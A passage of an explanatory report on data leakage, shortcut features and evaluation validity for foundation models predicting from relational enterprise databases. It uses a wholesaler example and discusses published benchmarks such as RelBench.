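# Leakage, shortcut features and evaluation validity for foundation models on relational enterprise data

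## Prediction from a relational database, and what counts as leakage

Most organisations keep their records in relational databases, which are sets of tables linked by keys. A company might keep its customers in one table, its orders in another and its complaints in a third. Predictive models use these records to estimate something nobody has yet observed, such as which customers will leave, which invoices will become overdue or how many units of a product will sell. Analysts used to build a new model for each question. Software companies and university groups now also offer foundation models, which learn from a large collection of datasets in advance and then predict on a new table or database without further training.

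Evaluators test such a model on past cases whose outcomes are already recorded. The test is fair only if the model receives the same information for each case that it would have received at the time. Leakage occurs when training or evaluation includes information about the outcome that would not legitimately be available at the time of prediction. A model affected by leakage scores well on past cases but performs worse in use, and it is often impossible to detect the problem from the score alone.

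### A wholesaler's database

Take a wholesaler that sells kitchen supplies to restaurants and hotels. Its database has four tables.

| Table | Primary key | Foreign key | Other columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | customer number | manager number | region, joining date, credit limit, account status |
| Orders | order number | customer number | order date, value, delivery date |
| Support tickets | ticket number | customer number | opening date, closing date, text |
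| Account managers | manager number | none | name, office |

A primary key is a column whose value uniquely identifies a row in its table. A foreign key is a column that holds the primary key of a row in another table. For example, the customer number in the orders table links each order to the customer who placed it. A hop is one step along a link. For a prediction about a customer, the columns of the customers table are at hop zero, the customer's orders, tickets and account manager are at hop one, and the manager's other customers are at hop two.

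On 1 March 2026 the wholesaler asks which customers will place no order in the next 90 days. The model predicts as of that date, which is called the prediction time, or in some papers the anchor time or seed time. The 90 days from 1 March to 29 May are the outcome window, and the wholesaler will not know all the answers until 30 May.

A model needs cases with known answers to learn from, and the wholesaler creates them by asking the same question as of earlier dates. The resulting task table has one row for each combination of entity (here, a customer) and prediction time, and each row has a label for the outcome.

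| Customer | Prediction time | No order in the next 90 days? |
|---|---|---|
| 1041 | 1 September 2025 | no |
| 1041 | 1 December 2025 | yes |
| 2230 | 1 December 2025 | no |
| 1041 | 1 March 2026 | to be predicted |

The window that opened on 1 December closed on 28 February, so on 1 March the wholesaler can label the 1 December rows for every customer. For rows dated 1 January, only 59 days of the window would have passed. Ranjan, Hudovernik and colleagues (2025) point out in *RELATIONAL TRANSFORMER* that forecasting labels of this kind do not exist in the original database and must be constructed from future rows. A task table therefore contains information from after the prediction time by design, and the difficulty is keeping that information in the label column.

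### Three families of model

Flattening is the oldest method. An analyst writes queries that summarise the linked tables into one row per customer, with columns such as the number of orders in the past 90 days, the days since the last order and the number of open tickets. A single-table model then learns from these rows. LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, is a typical choice. In *RELBENCH*, Robinson, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) call this kind of manual feature engineering the gold standard of current practice, but object that flattening loses predictive signal and needs extraction pipelines that frequently cause bugs. Each summary column needs its own date filter, and forgetting even one can leak data from after the prediction date into the features.

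Graph networks and transformers learn directly from the linked rows instead of from summaries. In the design that Robinson and colleagues implemented, each row becomes a node and each foreign-key link an edge. One network turns each row's columns into a vector. A sampler then collects the rows around one customer and drops any row dated after the prediction time. In each round of the graph network, every node adds up its neighbours' vectors and updates its own, so after two rounds the customer's vector reflects the manager's other customers as well as the customer's own orders. A small final network converts the vector into a probability. The Relational Transformer of Ranjan and colleagues works on single cells instead of whole rows. Its layers connect a cell with the other cells in its column, with the cells in its own row and in rows its foreign keys point to (the customer's account manager),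 and with the cells in rows that point to its row (the customer's orders and tickets). One further layer connects all cells with each other.

In-context foundation models need no training on the wholesaler's data. The user supplies a support set, such as 500 customers as of 1 December with their labels, and a query, such as customer 1041 as of 1 March without a label. The model predicts the query's label in one pass, without changing its parameters. TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, works on a single table, so the user must first flatten the database into one table. A relational foundation model accepts several linked tables. The Relational Transformer is also an in-context foundation model once pretrained, but it does not require a formal support set. Its input includes rows of the task table, with their labels, alongside the orders and tickets.

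SAP and NVIDIA both entered this market through acquisitions in 2026. SAP, the German business software maker, completed its purchase of Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, in July (Stan, 2026, *SAP's EUR 1bn bet on AI is about tables, not chatbots*), and made TabPFN-3.5 available to its customers in September (SAP, 2026). It also has its own tabular foundation model, SAP-RPT, which it plans to run on a computer aboard the International Space Station (Bown, 2026, *From Orbit to Enterprise*). NVIDIA bought Kumo, a start-up founded in 2022 whose KumoRFM models answer predictive questions about data in company warehouses. The price was at least 400 million dollars, according to 芯东西's *27亿，黄仁勋买下AI公司* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. NVIDIA has since presented a single-table model, Kumo Tabular (NVIDIA, 2026), and listed a Kumo family of models for structured business data,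 with weights that anyone can download (Briski, 2026, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*).

Much of the academic work comes from Stanford University. Jure Leskovec, a Stanford professor who co-founded Kumo, is an author of both the Relational Transformer and RelBench, the field's best-known benchmark. Staff of SAP Labs co-wrote the Relational Transformer paper. Some of the people who build the benchmark therefore also build models that compete on it. This is common in machine learning and is not evidence against the results, but it makes outside checks more useful, such as an audit of the cut-offs, dataset versions and tuning behind published RelBench scores.

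### RelBench and the measures of accuracy

Four measures recur in this literature:

- AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance, and papers often print it as 50.
- Macro-F1 is the plain average, over all classes, of each class's F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's picks that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the model finds).
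- MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average gap between the predicted number and the true one, in the units of the outcome.
- R-squared is one minus the model's summed squared error divided by that of always predicting the mean, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the mean.

RelBench is a public collection of relational databases and prediction tasks. The first version, by Robinson and colleagues, has 30 tasks on seven databases. The databases cover subjects such as online shopping, Formula 1 racing and clinical trials, and have 3 to 15 tables each. Every database has two fixed cut-off dates. Models are trained on rows up to the first date, tuned on rows between the two, and tested on later rows. The software hides this later data from models during the test, but Robinson and colleagues note that the designer is generally responsible for avoiding leakage over time.

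Using linked tables can make predictions much more accurate. On the task of predicting which Amazon book customers will stop buying, LightGBM reached a test AUROC of 52.2, barely above chance, using only the columns of the customer table, while a graph network that used the linked tables reached 70.4. This comparison favors the graph network, since few analysts would ignore the orders. A harder test compared graph networks with models built by an experienced data scientist who engineered features by hand for each task. The graph networks matched or beat those models with 96% fewer hours of human work, but this result depends on the skill of one person.

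Ranjan and colleagues used the same databases to test prediction without task-specific training. On databases it had not seen in pretraining, the Relational Transformer reached on average 90.3% of the AUROC of fully trained models. Further pretraining on the target database, though not on the task, raised this to 93.1%. Gemma3-27B, a general language model more than a thousand times larger, was given equivalent information as text and reached 83.7%.

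*RELBENCH V2* (Gu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) expanded the collection to eleven databases. One addition resembles the wholesaler's data, with about 4.3 million rows of sales orders, customers and addresses that SAP released from a business system. In all eight of its tasks, the model fills in a missing field of a record, such as the payment terms of an order, rather than making a forecast. The paper calls this autocomplete. The tasks closest to the wholesaler's question are those on Amazon and H&M shoppers, who are private consumers. The choice of measure also matters, because on one of the sales-order tasks, always guessing the most common sales office already gives very high accuracy. That guess would score poorly on macro-F1, which gives the rare offices as much weight as the common one.

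### Legitimate information

The standard definition of leakage comes from *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman and colleagues, 2012), which describes it as the introduction of information about the target (the outcome to predict) "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". The paper drew on commercial projects and controversies around public competitions. In one such competition, the 2011 IJCNN Social Network Challenge, contestants had to predict missing links in an anonymised network, and the winning team did so partly by working out who the members were.

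This definition depends on which inputs are legitimate, and that depends on what the model is for. An input is legitimate if the deployer could and would have it when making the prediction. Suppose an outside contractor runs the wholesaler's helpdesk and delivers the text of each month's tickets in the middle of the next month. The text of a complaint written on 20 February would then be unavailable for a prediction made on 1 March, so a test that includes it has leakage, even though the complaint predates the prediction.

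The commonest ground for ruling an input out is that it comes from the future, and Kaufman and colleagues treat the ban on such inputs as a basic requirement. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings*, a paper on predicting students' results from the logs of a learning platform, states the rule formally. Let R be the set of all records about one entity, τ(r) the time of record r, and t the prediction time. An input x is free of leakage if

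x = φ({r ∈ R : τ(r) ≤ t})

for some fixed function φ, so that no record later than t can affect x. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings* (2026) insists on the order of operations as well: filter first, and aggregate or join afterwards. If the wholesaler computes each customer's average order value over the whole orders table, joins it to the task table and then deletes all orders after 1 December, the average still contains the later orders.

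The rule works only if τ(r) is the right date for everything in the record. An orders table usually meets this condition, since an order happens once. A customers table often does not, because staff or software update its columns in place. Kumo AI's *how do i handle time correctness to prevent data leakage* gives the example of a column for the time of first purchase. If a customer joined in November and first bought something on 14 January, that column reveals the label of the row for 1 December, even though the customer record dates from November.

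The third element of Kaufman and colleagues' account is learn-predict separation. Each record first gets a tag, often a time stamp, that shows which targets it may legitimately help to predict. The inputs for each case must then be legitimate for that case, and the whole training set must be legitimate for every test case. The second condition is easy to miss. The wholesaler would break it by testing its model on the rows of 1 December after training on a row dated 1 November. That row's label depends on orders up to 29 January, which nobody predicting on 1 December could have known. The latest training date that fits this test is 2 September, whose label window closes on 30 November.

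### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage more broadly, as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from how people collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. They list eight types, each of which could occur in the wholesaler's project.

| Type | How the wholesaler could commit it |
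|---|---|
| No test set | The analyst reports accuracy on the same rows that trained the model. |
| Pre-processing on training and test data together | The analyst fills gaps in the credit limit column with an average that includes the test rows. |
| Feature selection on training and test data together | The analyst tries 200 summary columns, keeps the 20 that track the outcome best over all rows, and only then sets a test set aside. |
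| Duplicates | The same restaurant has two customer numbers; one falls in the training set and the other in the test set. |
| Illegitimate features | The model uses a "reason for leaving" column, which staff fill in after a customer has gone. |
| Temporal leakage | The analyst splits the task table at random, so the model trains on rows from December and faces a test on rows from September. |
| Dependence between training and test data | Ten hotels of one chain share a buyer. Six are in training and four in the test, while the wholesaler wants predictions for chains it has never supplied. |
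| Sampling bias in the test data | The analyst leaves out customers with fewer than three orders, who are the hardest to predict. |

The first four types all come from poor separation of training and test data, and software can prevent most of them. Target encoding, a form of pre-processing, needs particular care in a database with many keys. It replaces a category with a statistic of the outcome, so that instead of the manager number, the model receives the share of that manager's customers who lapsed. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) explains that the outcome enters the input if the share for a row includes the row's own label or labels from the test set. In the extreme case of a manager with a single customer, the share equals the label.

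Illegitimate features are harder to rule out. Kapoor and Narayanan do not divide this type of leakage into subtypes because, they argue, only someone who knows the domain can judge whether an input is legitimate for a given task. They instead ask researchers to justify each feature.

Temporal leakage is sometimes defined narrowly, as having test data older than the training data. The usual definition is broader and matters more in a database. It covers the use of any information recorded or changed after the prediction time. For example, a column for the time of first purchase can be filled in after the prediction time, and a chronological split does not stop a model from using it.

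However, dependence between training and test data is harmless, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, if the claim is about a population with the same dependence. The wholesaler wants predictions about its present customers, so having customer 1041 in both the September training rows and the December test rows is not in itself leakage. Robinson and colleagues report that the overlap between training and test entities in RelBench is 88% for the Amazon customer task and zero for predicting clinical trial outcomes, where each trial is new.

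This taxonomy draws on a survey of earlier reviews. As published in 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan's survey found 22 papers that documented such errors in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies by May 2024. These totals are a lower bound and don't show how common leakage is, because the reviews are not a coherent sample and most of them examined only the text of the studies, not the code. Some individual reviews do give rates. In law, 156 of 171 studies had pitfalls, while temporal leakage affected 11 of 58 studies in software engineering and 3 of 9 in IT operations.

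None of the 41 papers deals with sales or customer records, so the survey shows that skilled people often make these mistakes, but not how often companies do. Kapoor and Narayanan limit their claims to science. They note that engineers, unlike scientists, can check a model by deploying it on a small scale and seeing how it performs. The wholesaler can do this too, but it must wait 90 days for each result, and it will probably have chosen its model from published scores long before then.

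Their own case study covers several papers in leading political science journals that reported that complex models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method. All of these papers contained leakage. Some had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, and one had used proxies for the outcome. Once the errors were corrected, the complex models were no longer substantively better. None of the errors could be found by reading the papers, so the two researchers propose model info sheets, a questionnaire on which modellers must argue that each type of leakage is absent.

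### Faults that resemble leakage

Some models fail in use even though nothing has leaked. One cause is a shortcut, a predictive pattern that is available at prediction time but that the deployer did not mean the model to use. Suppose the wholesaler's sales director assigns every account that seems shaky to the same manager. The manager number then predicts lapses very well. It is in the database on 1 March, so the model may legitimately use it. But the wholesaler wanted to find trouble that the director had not noticed, and the model's predictions mostly reflect the director's own opinion. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) draws a similar distinction. In its terms, leaking features are illegitimate in themselves, while a shortcut exploits a spurious correlation between an irrelevant input and the label.

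Whether the new manager number is a shortcut or a leak can depend on the date of the transfer, even when the column and the value are the same. If the director moved customer 1041 on 20 February, the number is a shortcut. If the move took place on 10 April, after weeks without an order, and the customers table shows only the current manager, then a later test on the rows of 1 March contains a leak. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss a similarly ambiguous study, which predicted high blood pressure partly from the use of drugs that treat it. The model would not have this information for a new patient, and the prediction is trivial for a patient already on the drugs. Kapoor and Narayanan classify both problems as illegitimate features. Separating them seems more useful, because a time stamp can settle the first, whereas the second depends on what the user wanted to learn.

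A badly chosen outcome is a different fault from leakage. The wholesaler's label marks every customer with no order in 90 days as lost, including a ski lodge that has ordered every autumn for ten years. A model can predict this label accurately and without leakage, and still direct the sales team to customers who were never going to leave.

An outcome defined partly by the inputs is a borderline case of leakage. Suppose a wholesaler's sales department defines a lost customer as one without an order in 180 days, and the wholesaler predicts on 1 March which customers will be lost by the end of 29 May. The 180 days began on 1 December, so anyone who ordered in December, January or February cannot be lost by that definition. The model can identify all these customers from the days since their last order, a legitimate input, without predicting anything. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*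 (2023) counts any target built from the features as "feature-to-target leakage". *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, which deals with illnesses that doctors diagnose by an agreed set of measurements, argues instead that the measurements are a proper part of the input and that the problem is using them twice, in the input and in the label. The second view suggests a better fix for the wholesaler. The date of the last order is among its most useful columns, so it should keep the column and start the outcome window at the prediction time.

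Finally, the world may change after training. If a cheaper competitor opens in April 2026, customers will leave for a reason that no earlier record contains. The test score was still correct for the period it covered, and cleaning the data would not have improved the forecast. Kapoor and Narayanan treat this loss of accuracy in a new population as related to leakage but distinct.

Their category of sampling bias is close to that line. Suppose the wholesaler takes over a rival, whose 400 customers enter the database on 1 February 2026, and it has tested its model only on its old customers. If the takeover came as a surprise after the test, this is a change in the world. If the wholesaler already knew of it when designing the test, the test cases did not represent the population of interest, and the taxonomy counts this as leakage. The definition by Kaufman and colleagues probably would not,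 since no information about the outcome has entered the model in either case. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not treat sampling bias as leakage, but they include it because it also inflates the score. The narrower definition is more practical for someone who has to repair the fault, because deleting columns or filtering dates would not help this wholesaler, which needs test cases from the rival's customers.

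## Temporal leakage

The usual protection against temporal leakage is a date filter, which drops records dated after the prediction time. Leakage can still occur in four ways. A query may lack the filter, a summary may cover a period that runs past the prediction time, a record may be dated earlier than the day someone entered it, and a field may have changed since the date on its row. In the examples below, the wholesaler reads its database in July 2026 and tests a model on the task rows dated 1 March, whose outcome window ended on 29 May.

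### Joins without a time condition and overlapping windows

To summarise each customer's orders, an analyst joins the orders table to the task table on the customer number. If the query has no condition on the order date, every task row includes the customer's whole history up to July. A column for the date of the last order then reveals many of the labels. If that date is in February, the customer ordered nothing between 1 March and 29 May.

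Each row in the task table needs its own cut-off date, because the same customer can appear at several prediction times. Customer 1041, for example, has rows for 1 September, 1 December and 1 March. The query condition must compare the order date with the prediction time on the same task row, instead of using one cut-off for the whole query.

Leakage from overlapping windows is harder to notice. Suppose a finance table dates each monthly sales total by the first day of the month. The total for March 2026 is dated 1 March, so a filter that keeps everything dated up to 1 March includes sales from the first month of the outcome window.

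A similar fault affected the Temporal Graph Benchmark, a public collection of tests for models on networks that change over time. Four of its datasets ask how someone's future activity will be distributed, such as how a user's listening will be spread across music genres. Some methods answer mainly from the user's past labels. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*, compared the labels with the underlying events day by day. The documentation for three of the datasets describes each label as a summary of the week after its date, but each label summarised a single day about five days after its date. The evaluation software gave the label to the models as an input right after its date, so they received it before the day it summarised. The fourth dataset covers yearly trade between countries and gives all trade in a year the same date.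 The software passed that trade to the models before asking them to predict the same year, which let a simple counter with no parameters score perfectly.

To prevent this leakage, Wang and colleagues give every label two times: a query time, when the prediction is made, and an availability time, the earliest moment by which all the events the label summarises have occurred. A label may serve as an input only if its availability time is no later than the query time of the prediction. Enforcing this rule on the three daily datasets lowered the NDCG@10 score of every method that used past labels by 3% to 17%. NDCG@10 measures how well a method ranks the largest true shares among its top ten. The scores of methods that used only the events barely changed, so the ranking of methods changed.

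The wholesaler needs the same rule if it uses past labels as an input, such as whether a customer has lapsed before. For a prediction made on 1 March, a filter on row dates would keep a task row dated 1 February. But that row's outcome window runs to 1 May, so nobody could have known its label on 1 March.

### Event time and record time

Event time is when something happened, and record time is when it was entered in the database. Database researchers call them valid time and transaction time. For an order placed online, the two are practically the same. If a customer complains by telephone on 20 February and the account manager enters the complaint on 9 March, they are 17 days apart. If the manager gives 20 February as the ticket's opening date, a filter on that date includes the ticket in the data for a prediction made as of 1 March, although it was not yet in the database.

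Backdated records cause worse leakage when the delay in entering them is related to the outcome. For example, account managers may write up old complaints mainly when a customer threatens to leave, in which case the presence of a backdated ticket predicts the loss of that customer regardless of the ticket's text.

Filtering on event time can also discard legitimate information. If a customer gives notice on 20 February that it will close its account on 30 April, an event-time filter applied on 1 March drops the record because the closure is still in the future, even though the notice is already in the database and is probably the best predictor the wholesaler has. The filter should therefore use record time.

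Labels are different because they should describe what really happened. An order placed on 28 May and entered on 3 June belongs in the window that closed on 29 May. If the wholesaler computes its labels on 30 May, it will wrongly mark that customer as having stopped ordering, so it should wait until late entries have arrived. Wang and colleagues' availability time needs the same allowance in a business database, because it depends on when events occurred, not when anyone recorded them.

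*LEAF* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting using news events, provides a rare measurement of how often stored dates are wrong. Experts checked 500 dates that an automated search had attached to events, and only 305 matched the true date of first publication. In 43 cases (8.6%), the wrong date let in information from the future. After an automated fact-checking step, 405 dates were right and 8 cases still leaked, 5 of them by a single day. The error rate in business records may be much higher or lower, but a company can run the same check on a sample of its own records if it has an independent source for the true dates.

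### Overwritten fields

Customer 3107 joined the wholesaler on 14 June 2021. On 20 April 2026 a clerk changed the account status from "on hold" to "closed", and the software replaced the old value with the new one. The analyst who reads the database in July finds this row:

| Customer | Created on | Account status |
|---|---|---|
| 3107 | 14 June 2021 | closed |

A filter on the creation date correctly keeps the row, because 14 June 2021 is before 1 March 2026 and the wholesaler did know this customer on 1 March. But the row's contents are from July. The model learns that closed accounts rarely place orders and scores well on the test. In live use on 1 March, customers who will close their accounts in the coming weeks are not yet marked as closed, so what the model learned does not help find them.

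A point-in-time join, also known as an as-of join, prevents this. It attaches to each task row the version of a record that was known at that row's prediction time. Feature stores, which are systems that supply the same inputs to training and to live predictions, use such joins. The join needs a history table in which every change adds a row instead of replacing one. For customer 3107 the history might look like this:

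| Status | In effect from | Recorded on |
|---|---|---|
| active | 14 June 2021 | 14 June 2021 |
| on hold | 24 February 2026 | 9 March 2026 |
| closed | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 |

The join for the task row of 1 March then works as follows:

1. Find all history rows for customer 3107.
2. Drop the rows recorded on or after 1 March 2026. This removes "on hold" and "closed".
3. From the remaining rows, take the latest version in effect on 1 March, which is "active".
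4. Write "active" into the task row, and remove the current status column from the customers table so that it cannot reach the model by another path.

The same join returns "on hold" for a prediction time of 1 April and "closed" for 1 June. A join on the "in effect from" column alone would return "on hold" for 1 March, although nobody entered that status until eight days later.

Many databases keep no such history. The wholesaler may still recover old values from backups, monthly reports or the change log of its database software. A backup from the night of 28 February would show every customer's status for this test. If the software records when an account closes, the analyst can treat an account as closed on 1 March only if its closing date is earlier. This fails if a customer closed an account and later reopened it, because the table then shows only the latest state.

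If neither option is available, the analyst should leave the column out for every customer. If the status were blanked only in rows that changed after 1 March, the blanks would mark those customers, including all who closed their accounts. The model could then learn the same thing from the blanks as from the word "closed".

The wholesaler can also start keeping a history now, by copying the customers table every night or storing the inputs of live predictions for later replay. This won't recover the data for past dates, and the first labels will be ready only after 90 days.

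Kaufman and colleagues describe a case of this kind from IBM, where a project looked for potential customers partly by the words on companies' websites. The training data used copies of the sites archived after the companies had become customers, and some contained traces of the purchase, such as the name of IBM's WebSphere software. A website behaves like an overwritten field because new text replaces the old. Deleting the word "WebSphere" would remove the most obvious trace but might leave others, such as a press release about the new system. The right input was a copy of each site from before the purchase, because in use the model would assess companies that had not yet bought anything.

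### What a timestamp filter guarantees

Relational models filter rows by date themselves. The Relational Transformer starts from the task row it must predict and follows the keys outward. According to Ranjan and colleagues, it always includes the rows that a selected row's foreign keys point to, takes a limited sample of the rows that point back, and excludes any row timestamped later than the task row. It then adds all the filled-in cells of each selected row.

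*Relational Task Generation Language* (Kolesnichenko, Peleška and Šír, 2026) applies the formal rule for leak-free inputs to every row in the database, not just to the records about one entity. The model may use only the rows dated no later than the prediction time and the links between them. If the software applies this rule at every hop, no row with a later timestamp can reach the model, however long the chain of keys leading to that row. This is an advantage over flattening, which relies on many separate date filters.

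The guarantee covers rows and their stated timestamps but not the contents of the cells, so the "closed" in customer 3107's row passes the filter. Backdated tickets and monthly totals dated to the first of the month also pass too early. Rows without a timestamp always pass because their time defaults to zero, the earliest possible value. The wholesaler's table of account managers has no date column, so each manager's row enters every past prediction with its July contents.

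The Relational Transformer relies heavily on the past labels in its input, so they need separate attention. When Ranjan and colleagues removed the target entity's own past labels, the pretrained model's average AUROC without further training fell from 70.1 to 53.8. Filtering rows by date prevents these labels from leaking only if prediction times are at least one outcome window apart.

Developers also disagree about whether to use rows stamped exactly at the prediction time. Hayler, Flöge and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning*, found that the graph networks and the version of the Relational Transformer in their comparison use such rows when the prediction time coincides with the test cut-off, while methods based on flattening do not. They leave open whether this is permissible. It seems to depend on how the task defines its outcome window. A row stamped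 at the prediction time is not part of the label if the window begins just after that time, but it may be one of the events the model has to predict if the window includes it. The wholesaler's window includes 1 March, so its filter must keep only rows from before that date. Databases that store dates without a time of day need particular care, because a prediction made in the morning cannot use an order from the same afternoon, even though both have the same date.

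### Predictive Query Language

A filter inside the model protects only the inputs. Someone must also build the task table, and errors there affect every model that uses it. Engineers at Kumo designed Predictive Query Language (PQL) to automate this step. The user describes the prediction in a form similar to SQL, the standard language for database queries, and the software works out the dates and joins. Kocijan, Sunil and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Query Language*, explain how it works. In PQL, the wholesaler's question for one region would be:

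```
PREDICT COUNT(ORDERS.*, 0, 90, days) = 0
FOR EACH CUSTOMERS.CUSTOMER_NUMBER
WHERE CUSTOMERS.REGION = "north"
```

The PREDICT line defines the label by counting the orders from day 0 to day 90 after the prediction time and checking whether the count is zero. FOR EACH names the entity, and WHERE restricts the customers. The query contains no past dates; the software derives them from the window length.

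Suppose the wholesaler runs this query on 1 March 2026. The software can only use prediction dates whose windows have already closed, and it usually steps back one window at a time. The latest date is 1 December 2025, followed by 2 September and 4 June. For each customer and date, the software follows the foreign key from orders to customers, counts the orders in the window and writes one row with the customer number, the date and the label. If the customer table gives start and end dates, the software drops rows outside that period, such as those for a customer who had not yet joined. When it splits the rows into training, validation and test sets, it normally puts all rows with the same date in the same set. Because the windows do not overlap, no training label depends on an order from the test window.

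The finished task table links to the database through the customer number. For each row, the software must identify the records that could cause leakage. Kocijan and colleagues name two kinds: records used to compute the label and records inserted into the database after the prediction time. The same query can also supply the labelled examples for an in-context model. Kumo's relational foundation model typically takes around 10,000 examples from the most recent dates.

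The language's ASSUMING clause deliberately uses future information. It restricts the training rows to cases in which a stated event followed, such as customers who received a notification within a day of the prediction time. The model then predicts what will happen if the company sends a notification. This is not leakage as long as the company does send one, because the company knows its plan when it makes the prediction.

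PQL's weak point is its assumption that events are recorded when they happen. Its rule excludes records inserted after the prediction time, but the time column it expects in each table gives the time of the event. The two times agree only if staff enter events promptly and never alter them. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the databases they met in practice do not meet these conditions. They say that the procedure will produce inaccurate labels where records lack a proper timestamp or someone has modified them retroactively without leaving a dated trace. In the wholesaler's case, deleting a cancelled order in June would change the label for March. Manual cleaning usually makes such a database usable, but it takes labour and lowers accuracy because the team has to leave out otherwise valuable data. The paper's experiments measure how fast the software builds task tables, but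 they don't compare how often its tables and hand-written ones contain leaks.

PQL is proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect how it excludes records. The Relational Task Generation Language is an open-source counterpart with a similar syntax. It requires the user to state both ends of every time window, and it rejects a query whose label uses past data or whose historical filter uses future data. It also accepts ordinary SQL for cases that its own grammar cannot express, but it does not check that SQL, so the user is again responsible for the dates.

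### Faults in public benchmarks and generated features

Careful benchmark designers also make these mistakes. The Stanford Tabular and Relational Project states on its website that each RelBench prediction uses only information available before its reference time. But when Kolesnichenko and colleagues rebuilt RelBench tasks in their language, they found that some of the original hand-written SQL queries were missing time bounds, including those for whether a Formula 1 driver will fail to finish a race and whether a Stack Exchange user will remain active.

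The best-documented fault is in user-ignore, a task to predict which users will ignore invitations to events. Its database, rel-event, comes from a mobile app called Hangtime. Researchers knew of a leak in this database by 2025, when Ranjan and colleagues excluded it from their tests. *No Need to Train Your RDB Foundation Model* (2026) also excluded it. On 1 February 2026 the maintainers of RelBench merged a correction that regenerated the task's labels, which they released in version 2.1.0. Every model takes the task table from the benchmark, so a correct date filter inside a model would not have prevented the leak.

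Hayler and colleagues reran the affected methods on the corrected task and found AUROC scores two to six points lower than the published ones. The table shows two of their results beside those Robinson and colleagues originally reported, along with two tasks on other databases for comparison.

| Task | Method | Original test AUROC | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| user-ignore (corrected) | LightGBM | 79.93 | 77.72 |
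| user-ignore (corrected) | graph network | 81.62 | 75.87 |
| Amazon customer churn | graph network | 70.42 | 70.46 |
| Avito ad clicks | graph network | 65.90 | 60.87 |

The graph network outperformed LightGBM on the original labels but did worse than LightGBM on the corrected labels. A rule with no learned model, which predicts a constant for each user from that user's past labels, did better than both, scoring 83.99.

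The drop cannot be attributed to the leak alone, because Hayler and colleagues also tuned the models, which Robinson and colleagues had not done. The last two rows show roughly how much a re-run can change a score without any correction to the labels. The graph network's score hardly moved on the Amazon task but fell by five points on the Avito online advertising task. The leak is still the most likely explanation for the drop on user-ignore, because scores fell consistently across methods, but the exact loss for any single method is uncertain.

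Automatically written features can reintroduce temporal leakage after the benchmark has been repaired. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen*, gave a coding agent the training rows of each RelBench classification task and the summary columns their own method had produced. In a single prompt, they asked the agent which columns were useless and which new ones it could add with SQL. They then read the log of the agent's actions and asked it to check its own work.

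This check found two leaking features, both for tasks on the rel-event database. Each was meant to hold the average label over the past week, for example the share of users who had ignored invitations. The queries left out the label of the row to be predicted, but when that row's date fell in the middle of a week, the average could include labels from later days of that week. In the wholesaler example, the average for a row dated Wednesday would include the outcomes of rows dated Thursday and Friday.

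Xu and colleagues excluded both features from their reported results, so the paper does not show how much they would have inflated the scores. The agent had access only to the training rows, and the researchers found no sign that it had retrieved validation or test data. This kind of leak can therefore arise among the training rows alone, even when the test set is withheld. A safe version of the feature would average only labels whose outcome windows had closed by the date of the row being predicted.

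## Columns that restate the outcome

Some columns are unsafe even if they are never overwritten, because their contents come from the outcome. Such a column is called a target proxy, and a single one can produce a high test score. Date filters often miss target proxies because they check rows, not individual cells.

### How target proxies arise

The clearest case is a field that people fill in because the outcome has happened. When a customer leaves a wholesaler, a clerk enters a closure reason and the accounts department records a final invoice. Both fields stay empty for customers who keep ordering, so a model can identify those who left by checking whether either field is filled, whatever the reason given.

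Software can also compute a field from the outcome. In July the wholesaler's system works out each customer's rebate for the half-year to 30 June. A customer who stopped ordering at the end of February earns a rebate on only two months of orders, so many customers labelled "no order" for 1 March have small rebates. A label can also be computed from a column. *Label leakage unmasked* reports that public datasets for autism screening derive the label from a questionnaire score, so a model given the score or the answers only reconstructs that rule.

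A third source is a code assigned by staff who already know the outcome. Suppose the wholesaler's account managers set a service code to "W", for winding down, once a customer tells them it is leaving. *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (2017) describes a similar problem in a model that predicted whether patients would be admitted to hospital. The model's accuracy rose sharply when the researchers added diagnoses to the inputs. But doctors decide on admission when they make the final diagnosis, so the model had become little more than a lookup table of admission rates.

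Staff who only suspect the outcome can leave traces too. Doctors may start antibiotics because they suspect sepsis, and *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) warns that a model given a whole health record may find the final diagnosis among the doctors' initial hypotheses. Like a change of account manager, a "W" that a manager enters on a hunch is a shortcut if entered before the prediction time and a leak if entered later.

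Finally, an identifier or the order of rows can encode the outcome. The wholesaler's software might give closed accounts a new customer number beginning with 9, or an analyst might export the lapsed customers, append the others below them and number the rows. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a medical equivalent, in which one source supplies mostly positive cases, another supplies mostly negative ones, and patients are numbered source by source. It also describes a less obvious version, in which researchers cut the records of patients with sepsis at its onset but keep the full stay for everyone else, so that the time since admission reveals the label. The wholesaler would make the same mistake if it described lapsed customers as of their last order and all others as of 1 March.

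### Two columns with the same AUROC

Suppose a company has 1,000 customers on 1 March, and 200 of them place no order in the next 90 days. In July the closure reason column has an entry for 140 of those 200 and for none of the other 800. If the analyst ranks customers by whether the cell has an entry, a random lapsed customer has a 70% chance of ranking above a random active one and a 30% chance of a tie. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

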